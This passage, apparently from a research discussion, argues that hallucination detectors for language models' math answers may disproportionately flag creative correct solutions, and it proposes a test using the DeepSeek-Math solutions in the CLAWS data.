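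AGSER would probably flag B often, because a model that rarely lifts the exponent will usually answer the shortened question by factoring.

A trained probe's result depends on its training examples. Most GSM8K problems have an obvious method, so a probe trained on them gets few examples of unusual correct solutions. Standard scores would barely reflect poor performance on such solutions. Suppose a detector had an AUROC of 85% on ordinary correct solutions but 50% on unusual ones, and the unusual ones made up 5% of the correct solutions. Its overall AUROC would still be 83%.

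In the CLAWS data, Qwen's creative solutions fell, on average, between its typical and hallucinated ones. A hallucination detector with a single threshold along the line between those two classes would therefore tend to flag creative solutions more often than typical ones, producing extra false alarms. This is only indirect evidence, because the pattern may have other causes and may not hold for other attention features.

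An existing dataset could be used to test whether these detectors flag creative solutions more often than typical ones. The DeepSeek-Math test set from CLAWS has 456 typical and 160 creative solutions. One could run any of these detectors on the set, choose a threshold that flags 10% of the typical solutions, and count how many creative ones it flags. If it flagged 64 of the 160, or 40%, the detector would be four times as likely to reject a creative solution as a typical one. The false-alarm rate for all correct solutions together would be 18%, which would hide this difference. The margin of error for the creative solutions would be under 8 points, small enough to distinguish 40% from 10%.

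Comparing creative and typical solutions to the same prompt would also rule out differences in difficulty. But mathematicians would have to check the 160 solutions first, because a detector should flag any invalid ones.
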